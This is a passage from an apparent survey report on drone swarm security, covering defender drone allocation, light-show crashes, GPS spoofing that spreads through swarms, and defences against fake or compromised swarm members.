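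Mutzari and colleagues proved that S2D2 comes close to the best possible plan if the city divides into neighbourhoods that meet certain conditions. A drone must not have enough battery to move to valuable places in another neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods must have similar values, and there must be more than four times as many of them as there are drones on the larger side. Within each neighbourhood, a single attacking drone must be able to reach nearly everything of value, and a single defending drone must make a very large difference.

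The last condition is very strict. With four drones on each side and the required minimum of 17 neighbourhoods, a defending drone must cut the attacker's expected gain to less than 3 / (64 × 17), or about 0.3 percent, of what it would be without a defender. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the defender can't see an attacking drone until it has struck once, unless a single point holds almost all the value in each neighbourhood. The paper's small example map fails the condition because a defender there only halves the loss.

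Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be loose. S2D2 ignores places valued below a threshold δ, and its plan can fall short of the best one by up to 2 · A · P · δ, where A is the number of attacking drones and P is the number of strikes each can make. Errors in the small games add to this. For example, if A and P are both 4 and the defender rates places from 1 to 5 and sets δ at 1, the shortfall could reach 32 points. In the worst possible attack, the defender would lose 80 points.

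This version leaves out neighbourhoods worth less than three quarters of the most valuable one, on the assumption that an attacker would never choose them. Mutzari and colleagues also say that keeping each drone in its own neighbourhood suits officials who must be seen to distribute protection fairly, though residents of a neighbourhood with no protection may consider the distribution unfair.

If a city doesn't meet the conditions, S2D2 falls back on a standard clustering method and loses its guarantee. Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are restrictive, so the case for using S2D2 in real cities depends mostly on their simulations.

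### Tests on 80 cities

The simulations used the street maps of 80 cities, each with between about 2,200 and 277,000 points. Mutzari and colleagues gave the points random values, a few high and most low. In the standard setting, each side had four drones. S2D2 divided each city into 32 neighbourhoods, so on average a neighbourhood had a defending drone one-eighth of the time.

On average, the city's expected loss was 2.84 times smaller with S2D2 than with a greedy method adapted from earlier research. The greedy method uses the same neighbourhoods as S2D2 and posts drones in proportion to the value of each. Each drone starts at a random point and goes to the nearest valuable place that it can reach before the attacker. But S2D2 took about 15 times as long to calculate in larger cities, and 3.5 hours for the largest.

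Random values may not resemble those of a real city, so seven senior defence and security officials from the United States, the European Union, Asia and the Middle East rated types of facility by importance. Mutzari and colleagues applied the ratings to six cities. In the first round, the greedy method outperformed S2D2 in one city. In the other five, S2D2 did between 1.05 and 2.15 times as well as the greedy method, and its average advantage across all six was 34 percent. S2D2 did worse in the one city because the calculation was rough and used only three values of λ. With ten values, it outperformed the greedy method in all six.

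The average advantage of 34 percent is much smaller than the factor of 2.84, but it is probably the better guide to what a city could expect, because the values came from people who know what cities need to protect. The advantage was larger in one large city in the Americas, where S2D2 did two to four times as well as the greedy method with 4 to 12 defending drones and took three to four minutes to calculate. Extra drones mainly protected the places that the officials had rated highest.

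Mutzari and colleagues also tested what happens if the defender misjudges the attacker's priorities. When the defender's estimates were wrong by 10 percent, S2D2 still won in all six cities, by an average of 41 percent, compared with 34 percent when the estimates were correct. The errors probably didn't improve the plan, and the increase more likely shows how much the result can vary with only six cities. In another check, with five drones on each side, they changed the attacker's values by up to 100 percent, and the defence held up with some noise.

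In all of these tests, S2D2 also computed the attacker's moves. Mutzari and colleagues did this to give both defences a strong opponent, but the attacker therefore modelled the city in much the same way as the S2D2 defender. An attacker that used a different method would have been a harder test. The simulated attackers also couldn't change their plans after launch, which helped the defenders.

### What the S2D2 defender has to know

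S2D2 requires the defender to know how many drones are attacking, how far they can fly and how many strikes each can make. Mutzari and colleagues varied these numbers in their robustness checks, but the defender always had the correct ones. Real defenders may not know the size of an attack until it is under way, which is too late for a calculation that takes minutes. Mutzari and colleagues cite a study of The Hague in which the average drone flight lasted just under five minutes. A city could prepare plans for attacks of different sizes, but it would still have to choose the right one.

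In most of the simulations, the drones could move only six steps between points on the street network. That is probably a few street blocks, while an ordinary consumer drone can cross a whole district. A longer range makes the calculation much harder. When Mutzari and colleagues raised the range to eight steps for the large American city, the calculation took over an hour.

In the model, every interception also succeeds as soon as two drones meet. Interceptor drones, which armed forces now use in war, have to hit a small moving target. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, a neighbourhood that has a defender one time in eight is effectively defended only one time in ten. The plan would change too, because sending two drones to the most valuable neighbourhoods might be better. S2D2 doesn't count the harm from wreckage either, even when a drone is destroyed over a busy street. To avoid that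 harm, Chipade and Panagou herd drones instead of destroying them.

Despite these problems, the method can help a city that already owns defending drones decide where to post them, because a random plan based on the value of each place is better than a predictable one. But the tests compare S2D2 only with another way of using the same drones, so they don't show whether a city should buy drones or spend the money on something else.

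### Flights without satellite positioning or radio, 2026

The designs above need good information about where every drone is, and the defending drones in Brust and colleagues' design also need working radio links. An attacker may jam both satellite positioning and radio, and the city's own jammers could have the same effect.

*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone defence that uses neither GPS nor communication. The drones protect a moving vehicle rather than a city. They circle the vehicle until a hostile drone comes within detection range, then circle the intruder instead. If the intruder enters a smaller zone around the vehicle, they close in on it from all sides. If it flies away, they return to the vehicle.

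The defenders don't send each other any messages. Each drone watches the one ahead of it and the one behind it on the circle, and adjusts its speed around the circle accordingly:

speed = normal speed + k · (1/b − 1/a)

Here a is the angle to the drone ahead, b is the angle to the drone behind, and k sets how strongly the drone reacts. With three drones evenly spaced, both angles are 120 degrees, the two fractions cancel and all three fly at normal speed. A drone slows down when it gets too close to the one ahead, because a shrinks, and speeds up when the one behind gets too close. The rule needs no leader, and if one drone drops out, the others spread out to fill the gap.

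The vehicle also moves, so the drones must estimate its speed and direction from what they observe. They fly slightly faster than the vehicle and widen the circle in front of it so they don't fall behind.

Silveria and colleagues tested the system with real aircraft. They reported that three small quadcopters defending a wheeled robot detected, encircled and intercepted a fourth. Real drones drift and react late, so this test gives much stronger evidence than a simulation would that the drones can hold a formation without communicating with each other.

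The test conditions were still easy. The quadcopters were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system measured the distances between them, and the researchers added random errors to imitate real sensors. The robot moved at no more than 0.36 metres per second, slower than walking pace, and the quadcopters made no sharp manoeuvres.

The team also assumed that each drone could see in every direction and nothing blocked its view. In a street, a building can easily come between two drones circling a target. Under this rule, a drone that loses sight of a neighbour can't tell how far away it is and has no radio link to find out.

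## Accidents and false positioning signals in civilian swarms, from 2018

Civilian groups of drones also need accurate positions, and several have failed over cities. Light shows are the clearest examples because they put hundreds of drones in the air close to a crowd. Investigators often call these groups swarms, but each drone flies its own pre-programmed route. Drones in a Melbourne show flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid each other, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*. Nothing else would keep them apart if the positioning failed. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so the operator corrected it to within centimetres using a fixed receiver on the ground.

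### Hong Kong, 2018 and 2024

On 27 October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a performance over Victoria Harbour for Hong Kong's Wine and Dine Festival. There were no reports of injuries, and the police opened a criminal investigation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *More than 40 drones crash in Hong Kong light show*. The organisers blamed outsiders for interfering with the GPS signals. The damage came to at least HK$1 million (about US$127,500).

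The drones had a return function that should have flown them back to the take-off point. Such functions usually need GPS too, and a pilot can fly one such drone home by hand, but not 46 at once. Anthony Lau, the tourism board's executive director, said the interfering signals were so strong that many drones dropped, according to the South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*.

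An initial police inquiry ruled out hacking, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*. Rex Ngan, founder of a local drone association, thought somebody on the shore had probably caused the interference. He said tall buildings often disrupt GPS in Hong Kong, but only a powerful signal could have reached the drones from land. His explanation makes an accident less likely, but it was an expert's inference two days after the event, not the result of an investigation.

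Ngan suggested guiding show drones from the ground as well as by satellite. Thomas Ng, who ran the security firm Guardforce, blamed the contracts. He said clients often did not specify any level of protection against interference, so a company trying to maximise profit would spend less on it.

In September 2024, organisers in Hong Kong cancelled a show of 2,099 drones for China's National Day because of severe interference and used rehearsal footage instead, according to RTHK's *Drone show cancelled due to technical glitch* (2024). The organisers eventually attributed the problem to disturbances in the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, rather than to an attack. These disturbances, which mainly result from solar storms, had made the drones' GPS positions inaccurate, the South China Morning Post reported. The crowd learned of the cancellation an hour after the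 scheduled start, but the outcome was much better than in 2018 because the drones were on the ground when the organisers found the problem.

### Melbourne, 2023

The worst loss of drones among these shows came on 14 July 2023, when an operator launched 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour and lost 427 in the water. Nobody was hurt, and interference played no part. The ATSB checked for false satellite signals by comparing the positions on the operator's screen with security camera footage. The positions matched, which they would not have done if the drones had been receiving false ones.

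Wind caused the accident. The manufacturer's limit was 15.6 knots, about 29 kilometres an hour, and the drones met more than twice that on their way to the show area. The pilot had measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level with a hand-held instrument and pointed out to the copilot that they had not tested for gusts at the height of the show, but they took no more readings. The control software displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot did not know this, and the software had no wind speed alarm.

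Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were out of position. The group still began moving towards the show area on schedule, and within another 30 seconds more than half were reporting errors. The pilot's first command to stop and hover had no effect because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. The second command worked, but the drones were already colliding, and the control computer soon lost contact with almost 400 of them in 20 seconds.

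Ordering every drone home would probably have made matters worse, because the drones could not avoid each other on the way back. A large light show therefore has no safe way to stop once its drones are out of position, and the best protection is to find the problem before launch. The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind, requires two approved pilots at each show, and has set several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue. It also limits interruptions to the crew before launch. Less than 15 minutes before take-off on the night of the accident, the pilot was reprogramming the show to clear a boat's mast while the client was asking whether it would go ahead. The manufacturer was considering adding a wind alarm, according to the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025).

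### Orlando, 2024

The drones that failed in Hong Kong and Melbourne were flying over water. On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a show at Lake Eola in downtown Orlando, Florida. One drone, weighing about one kilogram, flew into the audience and hit a 7-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

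The operator, Sky Elements, had set out 500 drones. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of them did not accept the launch data shortly before the show. The crew restarted the whole fleet and withdrew two drones that still did not work. The layers of drones rose unevenly at take-off. Drones then collided as they moved into their first picture, and many fell. The crew had not sent out the file containing the final flight paths.

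In its final findings, published in September 2026, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over where the drones stood, WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reported. The centre in the software was about 5 metres off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

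The pilot had also entered the show's heading incorrectly, which rotated it by about 7 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at a distance r from the centre by

2 · r · sin(θ / 2),

so 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres away by about 12 metres. Small errors in a heading can therefore matter more than they appear to on a control screen. In Orlando, the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

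A geofence, a software boundary that drones are not supposed to cross, should have limited the danger. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer at the boundary from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. Together with the rotation, the old setting left less space between the drones and the audience than the company's rules required.

The company had no formal process for a second person to check these settings. That was probably the most serious weakness, because a second check of the centre, heading and geofence could have caught all three errors before takeoff. After the collisions, the pilot decided it was safer to let the remaining drones finish the show than to pause it and recover them in mid-air. They landed without further trouble.

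Sky Elements has since allowed more time for setup, expanded its pilot training, and required the chief pilot or a deputy to verify preparations before launch. The US Federal Aviation Administration suspended the company's waiver for drone shows while the investigations continued, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

### How one drone's error can make another crash

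In these shows, a drone in the wrong place endangered other drones only by getting in their way. In a true swarm, each drone steers by the positions its neighbours report, so a drone reporting a false position could also misdirect the others. A delivery swarm would also fly past buildings and over streets, where the operator could not clear people from the area below as it can for a show.

Yao and colleagues studied what happens when one drone in a swarm receives a false GPS position. They simulated an attacker who could deceive a single drone but could not read or change the swarm's messages or add a drone of its own. In their example, five drones on a delivery flight approach an obstacle, and one of them is about to pass it safely. The false signal then shifts another drone's GPS position, so the gap between the two appears too wide. To restore the formation, the steering rules pull the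 first drone back towards its neighbour and into the obstacle.

A drone can steer into a tower whose position it knows, because it steers by a weighted sum in which the formation rule can outweigh the avoidance rule. As an illustration, suppose a drone is passing a tower on its left, and the avoidance rule pushes it to the right at 1 metre per second. A neighbour on the left then reports a position 10 metres too far away. The formation rule adds 0.15 metres per second of leftward pull for each extra metre, or 1.5 metres per second in total, so the drone moves towards the tower at 0.5 metres per second.

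Yao and colleagues call this a swarm propagation vulnerability. It also makes a crash harder to investigate, because the drone that crashes is not the one that received the false signal.

If tall buildings disrupt GPS as often as Ngan says they do in Hong Kong, a drone flying between towers could report a position several metres wrong even without an attacker. Such errors come and go, but Yao and colleagues simulated a constant error, so their results don't show how often intermittent ones would cause a crash.

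### Testing a mission before it flies

Yao and colleagues built two testing tools, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary, to find these weaknesses before a swarm takes off. Both use fuzzing, a common method of testing software by trying many inputs and checking for failures. The designer supplies the steering algorithm and the planned mission. The tool simulates the flight without interference to check that it is safe, then repeats the simulation with false positions until a drone crashes or the tool reaches its limit on attempts. If it finds a crash, the designer can change the steering rules or the plan and test again.

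They tested two published steering algorithms in a simulator:

- The Vicsek algorithm, from 2018, keeps a group moving together towards a destination. Its developers had flown it on 30 real drones. In the tests, it had to pass one obstacle.
- The Olfati-Saber algorithm, from 2002, treats obstacles and other drones as if they exerted forces that push or pull. It had to explore an area 300 metres square with 14 obstacles.

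The swarms had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and the false positions were off by 5 or 10 metres. Yao and colleagues ran 100 missions for each combination and found no collisions without a false signal. The success rate is the share of missions in which a tool found at least one way for a false position to cause a collision or stop another drone from making progress.

| Tool | Vicsek | Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|
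| SwarmFuzzGraph | 48.8% | Found none |
| SwarmFuzzBinary | 60.2% | 86.5% |

These percentages measure how often a tool found a weakness, not how likely a real attack is to succeed. The simulated attacker knew the swarm's route, its steering algorithm and the location of the obstacle, which a real attacker might not know. A tool can also miss weaknesses, so the true share of vulnerable missions may be higher.

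The less thorough the search, the less reassuring it is to find no weaknesses. SwarmFuzzGraph found none in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in most missions. A designer who used only SwarmFuzzGraph would have concluded that every mission was safe. SwarmFuzzGraph relies on a model of the swarm that did not suit this algorithm, and it needs manual tuning. SwarmFuzzBinary avoids both problems but takes about four times as long.

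With the Vicsek algorithm and a positioning error of 5 metres, SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in 28 percent of missions with five drones, 42 percent with ten and 83 percent with fifteen. All the swarms started within the same limited area, so the larger ones were more crowded and had less room to avoid obstacles. A large swarm might do better if it spread out, but city streets leave little room for that.

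The simulations have other limits. Yao and colleagues changed the position readings in software instead of transmitting a signal, and they left out wind. Both algorithms relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. A drone with a camera or another obstacle sensor might detect the tower in time. Many delivery drones may have such sensors, but the show drones in Melbourne did not.

### Why checks on single drones miss the error

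Defences against false GPS signals exist for single drones, but many ignore errors of less than about 10 metres, because GPS readings normally vary and a stricter check would raise too many false alarms. This is reasonable for a drone flying alone with plenty of space around it. In a swarm, the error also pulls neighbouring drones off course, and one of them may be only a few metres from a wall.

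Installing the same check on every drone doesn't solve the problem. The drone with the false position is within the tolerance, and the drone that crashes has a correct position, so neither check raises an alarm.

Yao and colleagues argue that voting between the drones does not help either. Researchers designed such methods mainly for drones that send deliberately false data, such as different positions to different neighbours. Here, the affected drone sends everyone the same wrong position, so the swarm already agrees on it.

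### Retuning the steering rules

One remedy is to give the formation rule less weight near obstacles. In the example with the tower, halving that weight reduces the leftward pull to 0.75 metres per second. The avoidance rule still pushes the drone right at 1 metre per second, so the drone moves away from the tower. Designers usually tune these weights for flights with accurate positions, but Yao and colleagues recommend including sensor errors.

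Weakening the formation rule may cause a swarm to spread out and its drones to lose contact with each other. It may also replace one kind of crash with another. The Vicsek algorithm prioritises formation over avoiding collisions, and in the tests its drones hit obstacles. The Olfati-Saber algorithm has the opposite priority, and its drones hit each other. Some stopped to avoid an obstacle, became trapped between their neighbours and were hit by another drone. Others collided when they crossed paths while going around an obstacle.

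The higher rate for Olfati-Saber doesn't prove that its priorities are worse, because its missions had more obstacles and there are many more pairs of drones that could collide than drones that could hit a single obstacle. But it does suggest that a designer can't fix the problem just by raising the avoidance weight, and has to test each new setting.

Yao and colleagues found that missions are more vulnerable when drones pass close to obstacles, so planners can also leave wider margins around buildings or send fewer drones through a narrow gap. In a dense district, this may mean a longer flight over the rooftops.

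### Cross-checking positions

Cross-checking is meant to detect a false position, whereas retuning reduces the harm it does. In the simplest version, a single drone compares its GPS position with its motion sensors. If GPS suddenly places the drone 10 metres to the left but the motion sensors recorded no such movement, one of them is wrong. Yao and colleagues call for faster and more accurate checks of this kind.

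Members of a swarm can also check each other's reported positions by measuring the distances between them. Say three drones with reliable positions are at (0, 0), (30, 0) and (0, 40) on a map marked in metres. A fourth is at (30, 40), but a false signal makes it report (40, 40). The table compares the distances.

| Position of the checking drone | Measured distance | Distance implied by the report | Difference |
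|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 m | 56.6 m | 6.6 m |
| (30, 0) | 40 m | 41.2 m | 1.2 m |
| (0, 40) | 30 m | 40 m | 10 m |

The drone at (30, 0) barely detects the error because the false shift is almost at a right angle to its line of sight, while the drone at (0, 40) detects all of it. A single neighbour can therefore miss a false position that several neighbours, measuring from different directions, would catch. The three measured distances also fit only one point on the map, (30, 40), so the swarm can calculate the fourth drone's actual position. If the drones are at different heights, the swarm generally needs a fourth measurement to rule out a second possible point.

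Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, build a defence on this principle. It works in four steps:

1. Each drone measures its distance to the neighbours it has a clear line to, and compares these distances with those implied by the GPS positions.
2. Software converts the mismatches into a probability that a drone is receiving a false signal.
3. If a drone is under suspicion, the swarm selects neighbours with trustworthy positions and calculates the drone's location from their distances.
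4. The drone combines this location with its GPS reading, giving each a weight, and uses the result.

Constant checking uses power and radio capacity, which are scarce on a small drone, so the scheme also sets how far each drone reaches out for help. It uses two linked models from game theory. In one, the swarm plays against the attacker and raises its level of defence when the mismatches suggest an attack. In the other, each drone chooses its own effort while treating the rest of the swarm as an average, which is easier than modelling every drone separately. Wang and colleagues designed this part of the scheme partly to deal with free riders, drones that benefit from the others' measurements without making any themselves. Free riding could be a problem if several companies' delivery drones shared airspace.

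One study simulated 500 drones, one of which received a false signal for about three seconds. It assumed that a fifth of the swarm might misreport positions. During the attack, the study's scheme had a lower cost than three simpler strategies, one of which kept every drone cooperating at full range all the time. The scheme also returned to low power quickly when the attack ended.

The result is encouraging for efficiency but provides little evidence about safety. The cost combines delays, energy use and the risk from being off course, and Wang and colleagues did not report how close the reconstructed positions came to the true ones. The simulated signal also pushed the drone off course at about 12 metres per second, or some 36 metres over three seconds, whereas the errors in Yao and colleagues' tests were 5 and 10 metres. A scheme that catches a 36-metre error may still be too slow or too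 tolerant to catch the smaller ones, and nobody has yet combined the two tests.

In city streets, buildings would block some of these measurements, and a drone at the edge of the swarm or around a corner may have only one or two neighbours to check it.

Cross-checking also needs some drones whose positions are correct. When interference affects the whole swarm, as a solar storm can, the measured distances between drones still give the group's shape but not its location. The drones might avoid hitting each other while drifting together towards a building. They would need another way to find their position, such as cameras that recognise the ground below or the ground-based guidance that Ngan proposed in 2018.

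## Fake and compromised members inside a swarm: research from 2018

Cross-checking positions works only if most of the drones report their measurements truthfully. A drone that an adversary controls may send false ones, and the others can check only part of what it sends. They accept the rest because a drone that verified a neighbour's entire map would have to fly the whole route itself, and the swarm would be no faster than a single drone.

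### A swarm without a leader

Cooley, Wolf and Borowczak (2018), in *Secure and Decentralized Swarm Behavior with Autonomous Agents for Smart Cities*, proposed a steering method called SHARKS for swarms that circle a target, such as a burning building. Each drone keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour at a slight angle, so the swarm spreads into a rotating ring. The drones need neither a leader nor GPS.

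Cooley and colleagues called their method "impervious to adversaries". They reasoned that an attacker would have no central computer or leader to target, and that the ring would survive the loss of some drones. Their simulations measured how quickly a swarm formed the ring and did not include an adversary.

In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020), a follow-up to their 2018 work, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak point out that a SHARKS drone reacts to whichever drone is nearest and can't tell whether that drone belongs to the swarm. They simulated intruders that joined the ring and crowded the other drones together, running each of 3,024 settings three times. On average, the intruders opened gaps of 6 to 23 percent of the ring, depending on the size of the swarm and the number of intruders.

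Relative to normal spacing, the intruders widened the gaps more in large swarms than in small ones. They roughly doubled the normal gap in swarms of eight drones and made it four to five times as wide in swarms of 64. The widest gaps still appeared in the swarms of eight and the narrowest in the swarms of 64, but eight evenly spaced drones already leave 12.5 percent of the ring between neighbours, while 64 leave only 1.6 percent.

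In one setting, the drones moved twice as far to avoid their neighbours as to correct their distance from the target, and the intruders never opened a gap in the ring. This setting probably makes the ring slower to form, because swarms in the 2018 simulations formed it much faster when they gave more weight to their distance from the target.

SHARKS drones exchange no messages, so encryption would not have kept the intruders out. The drones would have needed a way to recognise each other.

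### What signed messages stop

Most swarms exchange messages, and an adversary inside one can abuse them in two ways. A compromised member can report falsely under its own name, for example by sending a wrong sensor reading. In a fake-identity attack, one compromised member poses as several drones. The fakes exist only as messages, but the swarm counts them when it votes or divides up work. Suppose ten drones vote on whether a street is clear. One compromised drone has one vote, but if it adds ten fakes, it controls 11 of 20 votes.

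Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the swarm's messages. A digital signature lets the receiver check which secret key signed a message and whether anyone has changed it since. If a trusted authority gives each drone a key before the flight, and the drones ignore messages without a valid signature, an outsider can't pose as a member and a compromised member can't invent fake members. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that without such a central authority, fake identities are always possible in practical networks.

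Digital signatures don't stop a compromised drone from sending false information under its own valid identity. They also don't prevent impersonation if an adversary has stolen other drones' keys. Keys are hard to manage when drones join and leave during a mission, as delivery drones from several companies might.

An identity check when a drone joins has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary may capture or hack a drone after it has joined, and that such a drone may behave well at first. They propose trust scoring, in which the swarm's manager mixes small test tasks with the real ones and records how late and how accurately each drone completes them. The manager uses each result to update the estimated probability that the drone is compromised. Suppose the estimate starts at 10 percent, and that uncompromised drones are late for 5 percent of tasks and compromised ones for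 40 percent. One late result raises the estimate to 47 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent.

The manager admits drones with good scores and rejects those with bad ones. In doubtful cases, neighbouring drones pool their records, and a drone that suddenly misbehaves loses more trust than it gained by behaving well. The scheme's weakness is its assumption that compromised drones perform tasks badly to save energy. A drone that flies perfectly but reports false observations would pass the test tasks.

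### Fake teammates in a building search

In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied fake identities among drones searching an unfamiliar building, a task that matters to emergency services. Eight simulated drones explored together, sharing their maps. Each drone announced which frontier, or edge of the explored area, it was heading for, and the others avoided that frontier to prevent duplicate work.

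The 70 simulated maps included ten each of offices, warehouses, forests, tunnels, three-storey buildings, atrium buildings and caves. One of the eight drones was compromised. It explored honestly under its own name but also ran up to eight fake teammates. The fakes claimed frontiers, which kept the real drones away, and sent false scans that made unexplored rooms look explored or showed walls where there were none.

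No drone crashes in such an attack, and the team has no obvious sign of trouble. It explores almost as fast as usual but stops early because the rest of the building appears to have been explored already. In one office, a team without a defence stopped after 233 seconds with 72 percent explored.

Without an attacker, the team explored 99.8 percent of the space on the first four kinds of map. With eight fakes that sent random scans, it left an average of 25 percent unexplored. The layout made a large difference:

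| Type of map | Left unexplored |
|---|---|
| Offices | 45% |
| Tunnels | 35% |
| Warehouses | 12% |
| Forests | 8% |

The explored share fell most in offices and tunnels because a few openings there lead to everything else, so a false claim or wall at one of them hides a large area. Fake members that targeted such openings hid whole floors. In the three-storey buildings, four such fakes cut the explored share to an average of 82.3 percent. In the worst case it fell to 34.6 percent, and the team hardly got beyond the ground floor. The share fell less in the atrium buildings because their floors meet around a wide central space that is harder to seal.

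### Five levels of defence

Mahesh and colleagues assumed that the drones do not sign their messages, and built a defence from the drones' own cameras and maps. Each level keeps the rules of the one before it and adds another:

1. Audit. A drone remembers which identity reported each part of its map. When it later sees that part itself, it checks the report. If too many reports from one identity prove wrong, the drone stops trusting it and deletes everything it sent.
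2. Presence check. When an identity claims to be somewhere in view, the drone looks for a body there. It rejects the identity if the body is usually missing. It also begins to trust identities whose map data has proved accurate.
3. Physical evidence. A drone trusts an identity only after seeing its body at least once. It also checks walls separately, because a few false walls can block a route without much effect on the overall error rate.
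4. Quarantine. A drone sets aside all maps and claims from an identity until it has seen the body, or until two other drones whose bodies it has seen confirm that they have.
5. One body, one identity. If several identities claim the same body, the drone assigns it to the one whose reported position is closest and treats the others as absent.

The audit has to allow for honest mistakes, since sensors are noisy. A drone therefore rejects an identity only when it is more than 99 percent sure that over 2 percent of the identity's reports are wrong. If it has checked n reports and found c wrong, it describes the unknown error rate with the probability distribution

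Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c).

If five out of 100 reports are wrong, the drone calculates a 98.4 percent probability that the error rate is above 2 percent, and it keeps the identity. If six are wrong, the probability is 99.6 percent, and it rejects the identity. After 1,000 checks, 31 wrong reports are enough for rejection. The highest error rate of any honest drone in the trial runs was 0.04 percent, well below 2 percent.

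The presence check uses the same kind of test. If a drone has looked for a body six times and never found one, the test gives a probability of more than 99 percent that the body is missing more than half the time. In the simulation, a drone detected a body that was there nine times out of ten, so an honest teammate would fail six checks in a row about once in a million.

### What quarantine restores, and at what cost

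The audit alone restored exploration to at least 99.4 percent on the first four kinds of map. It was much less effective at removing false data. The table gives the number of false cells (cubes 20 centimetres wide) in a typical honest drone's map when four fakes sent plausible scans.

| Type of map | No defence | Audit | Physical evidence | Quarantine | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 17,496 | 2,445 | 164 | 53 | 60 |
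| Warehouses | 19,737 | 5,337 | 2,155 | 66 | 61 |
| Forests | 12,906 | 992 | 323 | 50 | 54 |
| Tunnels | 122,971 | 66,507 | 38,925 | 120 | 107 |

Only quarantine brought the maps back to normal. A rescue team using a faulty map might avoid an open passage.

The second level sometimes did worse than the first. Against fakes that stayed out of sight, it left 2,168 false cells in a typical office map, compared with 935 for the audit alone. Mahesh and colleagues think that some fakes earned trust by passing on accurate data, and that the drones then accepted them as support for other fakes. If so, accurate reports are a poor basis for trusting a drone that nobody has seen.

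Quarantine slows exploration somewhat even when nobody attacks. With quarantine, the team needed 155 seconds to explore 90 percent of a map, about 16 percent longer than the 134 seconds it needed without a defence. Under attack by the more careful fakes, it took 164 seconds with quarantine and 213 with the third level, which kept sending drones to check what the fakes had reported. An emergency service would probably accept a delay of about 20 seconds, but the delay grows with the size of the building and was 41 seconds in the three-storey ones.

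### Where fakes still get through

Quarantine restored exploration in every setting but did not always remove the false data:

- With two compromised drones working together, 1,386 false cells remained in a typical map. Each drone probably vouched for the other's fakes.
- In three of the ten caves, between 993 and 13,871 false cells remained.
- In teams of 16 drones, 121 remained, compared with 65 without an attacker. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that fakes were more easily mistaken for one of the many real drones nearby.
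- When the fakes claimed positions right beside real drones, 782 remained.

The fifth level solved the last three problems, but Mahesh and colleagues did not test it against colluding drones. It also links each body to an identity permanently, so if a drone links a body to the wrong identity, the real owner looks absent from then on. This happened once, in a crowded tunnel. Across all 2,350 missions, only two honest drones lost the trust of a teammate, and their other teammates still trusted them.

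Larger teams were not more vulnerable overall. Without a defence, four fakes reduced exploration to 86.0 percent in a team of four but only to 98.6 percent in a team of sixteen, because a large team has enough real drones to reach the areas the fakes claim.

The simulation favoured the defenders. Every drone knew its own position exactly and could recognise other drones by sight. False satellite positions or ordinary drift might make an honest drone seem to be in the wrong place and fail the presence check. The researchers also chose most of the thresholds by hand, and may have used some of the test maps to do so. The compromised drone never sent false information under its own name. The audit should catch this in the same way, but nobody has tested it.

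### One radio behind many names

A drone that poses as ten drones still sends all its messages from one place. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used this to detect fakes without cryptographic keys or cameras in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*. A radio signal reaches a receiver both directly and by reflection from walls, so its strength from each direction depends on where the sender is. A drone can measure this pattern with an ordinary Wi-Fi card by moving slightly, for example by turning on the spot. If several identities have the same pattern, they probably share one transmitter, and the drone gives their messages little weight.

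In indoor tests with two quadcopters and ten ground robots, the method detected 96 percent of the fakes. The quadcopters, which had to position themselves to serve the ground robots, ended up an average of 3 centimetres from the ideal place even when more than three-quarters of the identities were fake. Reflections make the patterns more distinctive, so the method might work better among buildings, which hinder most defences. However, the tests covered only fakes among the ground robots, and in a swarm any of the drones doing the measuring might be compromised.

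### Accusations and blocklists

The simplest defence against members that send false values under their own identities is to ignore extreme values. To tolerate F compromised members, each robot discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives. It therefore needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, and at least F + 1 honest robots must observe something directly before the swarm accepts it. Tolerating 100 compromised robots would require at least 201 neighbours for each robot and 101 honest direct observers, which few swarms could arrange. The designer also has to guess F in advance.

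*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with accusations. A robot accuses another whose report contradicts its own observations, for instance when it reaches the reported position of a target and finds nothing there. It signs the accusation, and the other robots pass it on until it reaches the whole swarm.

A robot cannot tell whether an accusation is true, because compromised robots can make false ones. But if honest robots never accuse each other, at least one of the two robots in any accusation, the accuser or the accused, must be compromised. Every robot therefore runs the same calculation, which picks as many of these pairs as possible without using any robot twice, and blocks both robots in each pair.

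In an example with seven robots, two of them compromised, this blocks four robots and leaves three that everyone trusts. The two honest robots on the blocklist still follow the target and pass on messages, but the others ignore their observations. Each compromised robot can cause at most one honest robot to be blocked, so a swarm of 200 honest and 100 compromised robots would still have at least 100 trusted robots.

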